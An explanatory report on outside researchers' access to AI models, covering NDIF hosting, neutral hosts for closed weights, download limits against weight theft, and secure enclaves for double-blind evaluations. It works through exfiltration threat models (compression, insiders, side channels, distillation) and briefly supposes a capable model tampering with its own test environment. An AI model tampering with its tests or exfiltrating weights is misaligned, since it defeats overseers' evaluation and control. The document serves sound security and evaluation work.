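In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed the hardware as one Delta node with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and six nodes with four older A40s each. NDIF was originally planned to run on DeltaAI, which NAIRR also offers to applicants. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* announced that plan, and the 2024 paper still named DeltaAI as NDIF's main infrastructure.

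The same NDIF page lists the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and the 405-billion version and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as "warm". "Warm" presumably means that NDIF has to load the model before anyone can use it. The memory figures are consistent with this. According to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*, each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the node's eight have 1,128 in total. The 405-billion version of Llama takes 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek-R1 takes 671 even at one byte, so the node can't hold both at once. Someone who asks for a warm model would lose the quick start that the 2024 tests measured.

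The Llama models on the page are base versions, which Meta has not given the further training that teaches a chat model to refuse. This removes most of the detector team's need for request (a), although a base model also doesn't answer questions the way a chat model does.

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features models beyond these four, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and offers to deploy models on demand. NDIF can also deploy checkpoints, the snapshots that some developers save during training, so a team could look for the point at which a model's internal distinction between true and false statements first appears. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) said that a future release would let users deploy any model from Hugging Face, and recruited testers for a pilot.

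NDIF's descriptions of who may use the service are inconsistent. Its *Get Started* page says all its models are open for public use and offers a free key to anyone who registers. *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, a guide to an independent tool for training probes through NDIF, warns that only users based in the United States have access. The rule in *The Fabric* is the most specific and probably the one to go by. It is looser than NAIRR's, since a researcher abroad with an American collaborator appears to qualify. NNsight has no such restriction, and anyone with suitable hardware can install NDIF's published code and run their own service.

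The bigger difference from NAIRR is that NDIF doesn't require researchers to apply. The detector team would create an account and start. NDIF can allow this because a bad actor could download the same weights elsewhere. Researchers who don't write code can use Workbench to run experiments on NDIF's models from a browser.

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. NNsight also runs on a researcher's own computer, so this figure doesn't show how many of those papers needed the shared machines.

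### What open weights cost

NDIF's models are all open-weight. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that is roughly right, researchers give up little capability by being limited to open models, and much less than they have given up through their own choice of models.

The evidence for that choice comes from a survey in the 2024 paper. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took the 411 works cited in a recent review of interpretability research and removed surveys, papers without experiments, papers from before 2019 and papers that studied only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models. That left 184 papers. For each, they recorded the largest open-weight model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the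 papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The authors suggest that engineering and infrastructure are part of the cause. That is plausible, but their survey can't separate researchers who couldn't run a large model from those who didn't want one. A small model is quicker to experiment on and easier to understand, and some questions don't need anything bigger. The sample also depends on what one review cited, and the authors estimated the scores of some older models from their size. The survey stops in 2024, so it can't show whether NDIF has changed which models researchers study. *NDIF*, a conference abstract from 2026, still relies on a survey of 184 papers and uses it to report a 40% gap on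 MMLU between the models that researchers commonly analyse and the leading ones.

NDIF users may also be more than four months behind. Llama 3.1 was released in July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so the newest model on NDIF's front page in June 2026 was about 17 months old. Deploying models on demand would shorten this delay if the newer model fits on NDIF's hardware.

Whether NDIF can run the largest open models depends on how many bytes it uses for each parameter. If all 1,128 gigabytes of the H200 node went to weights, it could hold:

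| Bytes per parameter | Largest model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 564 billion parameters |
| 1 | 1,128 billion |
| 0.5 | 2,256 billion |

The real limits are lower because the activations need memory as well. A model with a trillion parameters would not fit at two bytes per parameter. At one byte it would leave 128 gigabytes for everything else, and at half a byte it would fit comfortably. Using fewer bytes means rounding the weights, which usually does little harm to a model's answers but changes its activations slightly, so a researcher who studies activations would have to check that a finding doesn't come from the rounding. NDIF uses one of Delta's eight H200 nodes. A second would let it hold the model at two bytes per parameter, since NDIF's software can spread a model over many GPUs.

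However, more hardware wouldn't help answer questions about a particular closed model. Epoch's four-month figure also covers only how capable the models are. The detector team could build its probe on NDIF, test it by intervention, and repeat the work on several open models from different developers. If the probe worked on all of them, that would be some reason to expect it to work on a closed model such as Claude.

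## Placing a closed model's weights with a neutral host

A developer could let outsiders study a closed model without publishing it by giving a copy of the weights to a third party, which would run the model and let researchers experiment on it remotely. David Bau, who leads NDIF, describes this arrangement in a short July 2024 memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*. He presents it as a middle way between closed models, which outsiders cannot examine, and open ones, which nobody can withdraw once released. His example of an open model is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published. People used it to make sexual images of children, and by then there were too many copies for the company to do anything about it.

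Bau proposes running closed models the way NDIF runs open ones. He envisions a network of hosts, including some with technical safeguards against copying and some that both sides can trust because they have no stake in the market. NDIF's NSF-funded service would be the first neutral host, a third party that keeps and runs a copy of a model for research and does not compete with its developer.

A neutral host is meant to protect its users as well as the developer. Bau points out that companies building applications on a model are reluctant to give their fine-tuning data to a developer that may become their competitor. The team with the detector for false statements also wants to hide its test statements from the developer, although it has no product to protect. A university would be fairly neutral, though some of its researchers will go on to work for the developer's rivals.

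The memo presents closed models as a later stage, and NDIF still hosts only open ones. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (March 2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues urged the US government to adopt the approach as a national standard. In their version, AI providers would keep their parameters private, monitor use and limit downloads. A developer could do all of this on its own machines and still decide who gets access.

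### The terms of a deposit

Bau proposes contracts and download limits, but he does not say who would hold the keys, who could withdraw the model or who would be liable for a leak. A developer's lawyers would ask about all three before they let a host have a copy.

The developer would first have to choose which version to deposit. The detector team wants the ordinary model that the public uses and, for request (a), one that refuses less often. Depositing the second version mainly adds to the danger that an approved user will misuse it. It adds less to the danger of theft, because anyone who steals the ordinary model's weights can remove its safeguards.

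The deposited model could also be an old one. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) discuss an international safety project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The project would get models through agreements with leading developers. They expect these agreements to be hard to negotiate, since participants might copy the weights, clone the model from its outputs or work out how the developer built it. But they suggest that research on a model's inner workings may not need the latest and most sensitive models.

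Leaking an older model would harm the developer less. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, someone who stole a year-old closed model would gain little that they couldn't download for free. The weights might still reveal design choices that the developer has kept in its newer models. For the detector team, a result on last year's model would show whether a probe that works on open models can work on a closed one at all, though it would not establish how this year's model behaves.

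The host would store the weights in encrypted form. If the host also holds the key, the developer depends on the honesty and competence of the host's staff. A developer that keeps the key can stop the research at any time by refusing to unlock the model. They could split the key so that loading the model requires both of them, or keep it in hardware that releases it only to software they have both approved. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving access to weights only to people who need it and only while they need it. Using a neutral host makes this harder because it adds a second group of administrators.

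Since users never receive the weights, the developer could withdraw the model by asking the host to delete them. But an unrestricted right to do this would let the developer end a study that was about to embarrass it. The contract could let the developer suspend access immediately in a security emergency but require, say, six months' notice for any other withdrawal, so that approved projects could finish. Someone other than the developer would have to judge what counts as an emergency.

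Bau lists automatic updates as an advantage, because the host could respond to a newly discovered risk for all users at once. But they would make research harder, since a probe trained on one version's activations may fail on the next, and nobody could repeat a published experiment if the host had replaced the model. It would be better for the host to add new versions beside the old ones, and to change the safeguards around a model instead of its weights. The host would probably keep one version loaded and the others in storage, since the largest models take up so much memory.

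To enforce a download limit or investigate a leak, the host would also have to log who ran which code on which version, and how much data left. But the same logs would contain the team's test statements. Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service runs closed models for paying customers, deals with a similar conflict by withholding some logs from the developer. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it stores prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and may review them, because the developer requires human review, but it doesn't share them with the developer. A June 2026 edition still described a setting that let AWS share such data with developers, and this setting was mandatory for some models. A year-long study needs more stable terms, so a research host should fix them in the deposit contract.

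Liability may be the hardest term to agree on. Bau wants contracts that forbid users from extracting the weights, but a user who broke such a contract might be unable to pay the developer's damages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, several times NSF's award for the NAIRR Operations Center. Few universities would accept unlimited liability for a loss that could be so large, and a low cap would leave most of the loss with the developer. Insurers would have little data for pricing the risk, because as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft.

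If the weights appeared online, nobody could easily tell whether the developer's copy or the host's had leaked, so it could be difficult to prove who was at fault. The developer could make tiny changes to the host's copy to identify it later, but it would have to tell researchers about them, because the changes would slightly alter the model's activations.

### How long copying would take

Bau's main technical safeguard is a limit on how much data users can download. He argues that researchers can do all their legitimate work on the host's machines and download very little. The limit can therefore be so low that copying the model would use up all users' bandwidth for months or years, which a vigilant host would notice.

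The minimum copying time is the size of the model divided by the daily limit. As an illustration, take a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes, and a limit of 5 gigabytes a day for all users together:

2,000 GB / 5 GB per day = 400 days.

A thief could shorten this by rounding the parameters to half a byte each before taking them out, which leaves 500 gigabytes and takes 100 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression makes theft easier in this way. The same illustrative model with other limits gives:

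| Daily limit for all users | Copying time at 2 bytes per parameter | At half a byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 2,000 days | 500 days |
| 5 GB | 400 days | 100 days |
| 50 GB | 40 days | 10 days |

The download limit has to cover all users together. If 100 users could each download 5 gigabytes a day, a thief who controlled all their accounts could copy the full 2 terabytes in four days. If all users shared a limit of 5 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would leave none for anyone else, and the other users would soon complain. A thief who took only a tenth of it to avoid notice would need 4,000 days, or almost 11 years.

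Slowing a theft helps because a stolen model loses its advantage as open models improve. If open models stay about four months behind, a thief who starts copying a brand-new model and finishes after 400 days will have a model worse than the open ones available by then. A thief who copies a compressed version in 100 days might still have a model slightly ahead of them. Lowering the limit to 4 gigabytes a day would extend the compressed copy to 125 days, just over four months.

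*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that a limit on how much data can leave a data centre works however an attacker got in, because nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes if only 10 gigabytes leave. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for organisations to set the limit according to the size of the model and to enforce it in hardware, so that it still holds if monitoring fails. Anthropic already uses this method, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), but its customers mostly download text, while researchers would also want activations.

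That difference matters because text takes up little space and compresses very well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests using this to set stricter limits without hurting legitimate users. Activations probably compress much less. Take the detector team's 10,000 statements of 20 tokens again, this time on a trillion-parameter model with 100 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers per token at two bytes each:

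- Every layer's output for every token comes to 655 gigabytes, the whole service's allowance for 131 days.
- One layer's output at the last token of each statement comes to 328 megabytes. About 15 teams a day could download that much.
- If the team trains its probe on the host's machines and takes home only the coefficients, it downloads about 33 kilobytes.

A strict limit therefore pushes researchers to do their analysis at the host. Bau and colleagues accept that this requires enough computing power inside the secure system for the researchers' own work. The host would have to provide that in addition to running the model. It would also see more of each study than it does when a team downloads some activations and analyzes them on a laptop.

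### Imitation, insiders and intruders

A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers without copying any weights, a practice called distillation. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an article from the investment firm Foundation Capital, reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A download limit offers little protection against it. At roughly four bytes of text per token, a daily allowance of 5 gigabytes would hold about 1.25 billion tokens, which could include a large training set.

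The host adds little risk by sharing the model's ordinary answers, because a competitor could collect them through the developer's commercial API. A research host would also supply activations and the scores the model uses to choose each word, which would make the model easier to imitate. Reuel and colleagues list these scores among the things attackers may use to extract or replicate a model, and call for research to measure the threat. The host could limit queries and watch for users who seem to be collecting training data, but a large legitimate experiment might look much the same.

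The limit also doesn't prevent misuse by someone the host has approved. Instructions for a cyberattack take up a few kilobytes, so the host has to rely on vetting to address that danger.

People inside the host are harder to guard against than users. The argument about 10 gigabytes holds only if the limit covers every way data can leave, and an administrator might raise the limit or walk out with a hard drive. Intruders may also be able to bypass the service that researchers use. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes attacks from neighbouring machines, other processors on the same internal network and devices attached to the server. A model in service is an attractive target because its weights stay in memory, unchanged, for long periods. Encrypted hardware can block some of these attacks.

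NDIF shares its supercomputer with many other users. To reassure a developer, it might need separate machines and fewer administrators. Each closed model it accepted would also make it a more attractive target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closing the security gaps at AI companies would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. A university host would need much of the same protection but would lack the revenue to pay for it.

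### Closed weights on other organisations' machines

Developers already let other companies hold their closed weights for commercial use. AWS's *Data protection* says that, in each region where Bedrock is available, AWS owns and operates a separate account for each model provider. When a provider delivers a model, AWS copies the provider's software into that account. The provider cannot access the account, Bedrock's logs, or customers' prompts and answers. The forum thread *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* quotes earlier AWS documentation, which said that each provider uploaded its models to an "escrow account".

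Apart from its commercial purpose, this arrangement is close to what Bau proposes. Giving up physical control is not unusual either. Jain and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all do so when they run models in other companies' data centres. Developers and hosts have evidently worked out many of the questions about delivery, custody and logging.

But Bedrock's customers pay for a model's answers and don't get its activations. Anthropic also keeps some control, because it decides which Bedrock customers may use its models without data retention. And AWS isn't neutral, since Amazon builds its own models. If developers accept a competitor as host when it brings in revenue, the lack of a neutral host is probably not the main reason they haven't deposited models for research.

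OpenAI has also placed a closed model with a public institution. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other US nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine under an agreement announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage in Keating's (2026) *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that is quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

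Scientists at the laboratories use the machine for national security research, such as studying how plutonium ages. The announcement mentions no research on o3's internals, and the detector team could not simply apply to use a classified machine. Still, OpenAI was willing to hand over a recent model's weights to a public body with guards and a classified network, which few universities could offer. The arrangement also gave OpenAI a role in national security work.

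No comparable deposit of a current closed model for outside research was known as of March 2026. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (March 2026) reports no known closed model whose internal states are available to researchers, and none since the now-retired GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that provides full output probabilities.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends controlled access for models too dangerous to publish but useful to science. Vetted researchers could download some of these models, or work in an environment where they can't access the raw weights. Its precedents are medical repositories such as UK Biobank, which give health data only to approved users. They are good examples of vetting, but unlike a developer that built its model to sell, UK Biobank collected its data for researchers to use.

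## Keeping weights and tests secret from each other with secure enclaves

A neutral host's staff could see both the developer's weights and the researchers' tests. A secure enclave would reduce how much anyone has to trust those staff. An enclave is a protected region of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts so the machine's operator cannot read it. A developer can load its weights into the enclave, a tester can add its questions, and the machine can run the test without showing either side the other's data. OpenMined, a non-profit and NAIRR partner, has built software called PySyft that lets two organisations do this. OpenMined mainly performs one of an intermediary's five functions, securing the exchange.

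### Why each side has something to hide

When an evaluator tests a closed model through its API, the developer receives every question in plain text. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't check, and the questions could end up in a later model's training data by accident. If the developer handed over the weights, the evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

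Leaked questions make scores hard to interpret. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data for about half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that such leaks inflate scores more in larger models. They also cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. Secret questions wouldn't prevent that, because a developer could send 27 versions into an enclave and announce the best result unless the evaluator limited the attempts or reported them all.

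Evaluators have other reasons for secrecy. A government's test questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that private auditors could build a business on test questions if they could keep them secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. For developers, even the size of the weights can be sensitive, as McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) note in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post from the enclave company Tinfoil.

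### From a secret in the chip to a verified machine

The process starts at the factory, where the maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The maker publishes a certificate that vouches for the public key. If the secret numbers leak, or the maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, the later steps give no protection.

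Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who opened the server and read its memory would find only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data in an enclave, but the programs inside work on readable data. One of those programs could still copy the evaluator's questions to the developer, and a remote login could still let an administrator change the code. The enclave therefore needs modified software without such openings, and the evaluator needs to know that the enclave is running only this software.

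To establish this, the machine measures its software. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. In simplified form, the chain of measurements is

M_k = H(M_{k−1} ‖ L_k).

Here L_k is the software in layer k, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is the hash function. Changing any layer changes every later value, including the last.

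The chip puts the measurements in a signed report called an attestation. The evaluator first sends a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, which ensures that the questions go to the enclave described in the report and not to another machine presenting a copy of the report.

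Large models run mainly on GPUs, so GPUs need the same protection. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU has its own private key, fused in at manufacture. The model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights only after a verification service has checked the GPU's report together with the main processor's.

A measurement is useful only if the evaluator knows which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore call for reproducible software, meaning published code that anyone can build into an identical file. The evaluator can rebuild it, or ask someone it trusts to do so, and compare the result with the report. If the operator has substituted other software, one person who rebuilds the code honestly can expose the substitution. The lowest layers of code, inside the processor, remain secret, so users have to trust Intel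 or AMD on those layers. An evaluator can at least refuse machines where that code is out of date.

The evaluator sends its data only if the signature, the random number and every measurement are correct. These checks establish only limited facts about the enclave. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes using enclaves to show applicants for public grants which model and instructions an agency used to assess them. He stresses that attestation can't show that the assessment was fair.

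Attestation also describes the software as it was at launch. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very capable model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt immediately. That would require measuring the software while it runs, but the checks they describe take place as each layer loads.

### What a second party adds

Cloud customers normally use enclaves to hide data from the cloud company. In a model test, two customers share one enclave and also want to hide data from each other. Trask and colleagues begin with the millionaires' problem, a puzzle in which two rich people want to learn who has more money without revealing their balances. The two could start an enclave running a published program that takes both balances, outputs whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would check the attestation before entering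 a balance.

This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. But a developer may not want to show the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may not want to show how it scores the answers. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that even secret code is made of simple operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that are not secret. Each side can hide parts of its code as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. A library called syft-restrict performs this check.

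With PySyft, a test goes as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
4. Each side uploads its real weights or questions and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
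5. Both sides review the code and approve it.
6. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever side, or sides, they have agreed on.

The agreed list closes the direct ways out, but hidden code also helps to produce the results. If the developer received detailed results, its hidden code could in principle use ordinary arithmetic to encode the evaluator's questions in them. A short result leaves little room for this. Suppose that a test has 12,000 questions and the enclave releases only the number of unsafe answers. That number has 12,001 possible values, so it carries at most

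log₂(12,001) ≈ 13.6 bits,

which is less than a computer normally uses to store two letters.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined has been developing PySyft since 2017. Beers and Toner describe an early project in 2023 with Dailymotion, a French video site. Researchers wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on real records of its algorithm's recommendations. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, and they never saw the records. They could not hide their own code or data from the company.

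In 2024 OpenMined tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open-weight model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that verified it.

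With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The team also wanted to assess how long each organisation took to gather its internal approvals, but it published no figure. Beers and Toner say only that the evaluation ran in under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave.

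The trial tested the procedure without protecting any real secrets. The model and the questions were public, Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code, and the outside researcher could see the model's full design. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock web browsers show for a secure connection.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came two years later. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. "Double-blind" here means the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. The model ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it was fairly small, and Google may have been unwilling to risk a larger one.

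The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a public body, ran the other test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either test.

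Trask and colleagues don't report the scores, number of prompts, running time or cost of these tests. Their paper is evidence that the system worked and that Google's legal and security staff were willing to let it run, but not of how safe the model is. Running AILuminate's public practice prompts too would have been useful. If the model had done much better on those than on the reserve, it might have learned them in training, which is the problem the scheme is meant to solve.

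They conclude that the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, not the computing. The 2024 timings support this, although five questions and a tiny model require very little computing. The Gemini tests would have been better evidence if the paper had reported how long each stage took.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

*Double Blind Evals* puts the extra computing time at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 post on NVIDIA's technical blog, not from measurements in the pilot. The report on the 2024 trial also cites an outside figure of under 5%. NVIDIA now claims that its newer Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of their normal speed in enclave mode. This figure is also from the manufacturer's own testing and describes the best case.

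McCann-Sayles and Verma report worse results from tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that used Tinfoil's enclaves. On eight NVIDIA H200s, GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, took 6.7% longer to generate text in an enclave. With a tool attached that reads the model's activations, the enclave added 33.4% to the time. Tinfoil has an interest in the results, but it also explains what takes up the extra time.

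The GPU itself runs at almost full speed in an enclave, but the machine has to encrypt the traffic between the GPU and the main processor. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions. Normally the software records the whole sequence and replays it with a single command, so there is little traffic to encrypt. The tool for reading activations can't run during a replay. The main processor therefore has to send the instructions separately, and the encryption slows down each one. Detailed timings for another model separate the two effects:

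| Set-up | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text generation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| No replay, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| No replay, tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Reading activations in the enclave took almost five times as long as generating text on an ordinary machine (2.168 / 0.445 ≈ 4.9). Most of this slowdown comes from the tool, which takes about 3.5 times as long even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off replay only for the layers that a researcher wants to read, which should recover some of the speed.

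Trask and colleagues expect that models with trillions of parameters will need enclaves that span many machines, and they leave this to future work. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model.

### Whom the evaluators still had to trust

Enclaves still require trust. Trask and colleagues say that users are safe as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude against them. In the 2024 trial, Anthropic supplied the model, Microsoft ran the cloud, and AMD and NVIDIA made the chips, but in the 2026 pilot, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud. Google's dual role would matter less if the pilot had followed its design, since an enclave is meant to protect data even from the operator. But Trask and colleagues acknowledge three departures from the design, each of which gave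 Google more control.

The team decided that running Gemini without Google's proprietary code would take too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the agreed list of operations. AVERI knew and accepted this. The enclave's operating system was also not fully reproducible. Google publishes the expected measurements, the source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody outside Google can rebuild the exact file because this requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

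The evaluators therefore relied on Google to confirm that a machine in Google's cloud was running the right software, some of which they couldn't inspect. They had some independent protection, because Intel and NVIDIA made the hardware that encrypted the memory and OpenMined's software managed the exchange. There is no sign that Google took the prompts, and getting caught would have harmed it far more than the prompts would have helped it. The arrangement was probably safer than an API with a promise not to keep logs, but it was weaker than the "cryptographic guarantees" in the paper's abstract.

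All 30 of the paper's authors belong to organisations that took part, and 15 of them list Google as an affiliation. Andrew Trask, the lead author, lists both Google and OpenMined, and Google was an early funder of PySyft. Readers have no independent account of the pilot to compare with this one. To its credit, the team reported the three departures from the design in the paper.

Another cloud company could host the enclave, and someone other than the developer could verify it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* points out that anyone can run the verification service, although users have to trust whoever does. A university or public agency acting as an intermediary could run it without ever holding a readable copy of the weights.

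Researchers have also found weaknesses in several generations of enclave chips, and manufacturers have improved the hardware in response. Both sides should expect that a chip that seems secure today may later prove vulnerable.

Keeping the prompts secret also has drawbacks. A developer that can't see them can't watch for misuse, which matters most if the enclave holds a version of the model that refuses less often. The developer also can't tell whether a bad score comes from its model or from badly written questions. A third party that both sides trust could examine a sample of the prompts, but then one more organisation would know them.

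The evaluator can't be sure that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. Attestation can identify a particular set of weights, but someone still has to compare those weights with the ones running on the developer's commercial servers. Beers and Toner list protection against swapped models as a possible future feature. They also argue that privacy, security and intellectual property no longer give developers a conclusive excuse for refusing access. The 2026 pilot suggests that claim was premature in 2025, at least for evaluators who want to check all the code that handles their questions. Under OpenMined's procedure, a developer can still reject any test it dislikes, and Beers and Toner look to legislation to address this.

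### Why fixed tests are easier than exploration

Both enclave trials asked a model questions fixed in advance. For this kind of test, the two sides can review the code once, run it on thousands of questions and release a small result. A researcher exploring a model writes new code after seeing each result, and both sides would have to approve every change. If each approval took the 27 minutes of human work that the 2024 trial needed, 100 experiments would take about 45 hours of joint meetings. Practice and standard code would shorten this, but the 2024 participants had no real secrets to protect, and reviewers who did would probably be slower.

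The results of exploratory research are harder to release safely. An enclave ensures that only the approved code runs, but it doesn't check whether the output is safe to release. If the approved code returns activations, the enclave releases them, and the recipient may be able to use them to reconstruct part of the model. Someone has to limit what may leave the enclave, just as a neutral host would. The number of unsafe answers in the example above carries less than 14 bits, while the 33 kilobytes of probe coefficients in the neutral-host example are roughly 19,000 times as much.

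Pour Demain's design allows some of this research. Evaluators could record activations, steer the model by changing them, and trace which parts of the model handle which inputs, while the system restricts and monitors what they take out. The speed tests above used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, and showed that such work is practical inside an enclave. But the tests ran on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, so they could not show whether the limits on output would satisfy a developer that keeps its weights secret.

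Many developers would also want to hide the model's architecture, which researchers normally need to know to decide what to read or change. The team behind the 2024 trial suggested adapting NNsight, the library behind NDIF, so that researchers could propose experiments without learning the details of the architecture. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still list hiding it as future work.

The team with the detector for false statements could run request (a) as a fixed test. It would upload its statements and receive the answers, if the developer agreed to put a version of the model with fewer refusals in the enclave. For request (b), the team could explore with an open model on NDIF and send only the finished experiment into the enclave. The enclave would train the probe on the closed model's activations, alter those activations to test the probe, and release a few accuracy figures. But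 if the probe failed, the team would learn very little about why. An enclave could also keep the team's training examples secret for request (c), but neither enclave trial included fine-tuning.

### Purely cryptographic alternatives

Some cryptographic methods could in principle protect both sides without anyone having to trust a chip maker. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation divides a calculation among several parties so that none of them sees the others' inputs. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that it ran a particular model correctly without revealing the weights, though the developer would still see the test questions unless another method hid them.

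Bicakci, writing in April 2026, considers all of these impractical for large models. Homomorphic encryption is too slow by several orders of magnitude. Multi-party computation has similar overheads, and the communication it needs scales badly with model size. Zero-knowledge proofs work for some smaller neural networks, but generating them for models with tens of billions of parameters takes too much computing. He gives no timings or prices, so these are rough judgements. As an illustration, a thousandfold slowdown would stretch a one-hour test to about 42 days, while the 11% slowdown that Tinfoil reports for ordinary text generation would add less than seven minutes.

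He suggests running the model in an enclave and using the slower methods only for small, sensitive steps such as adding up the scores. In a test like AVERI's, this could protect the final tally even if the enclave failed, but the secrecy of the weights and prompts would still depend on the hardware.

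## Government AI institutes as a route to models for outside researchers

Britain's AI Security Institute did the testing in the 2024 enclave trial, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute did it in the 2026 trial. Government institutes like these study powerful AI models, usually by agreement with the companies that build them. An institute is an evaluator when its own staff run the tests, and becomes an intermediary only when it helps someone else get access to a model, for example by including a university team in its agreement with the developer or by paying for the team's queries.

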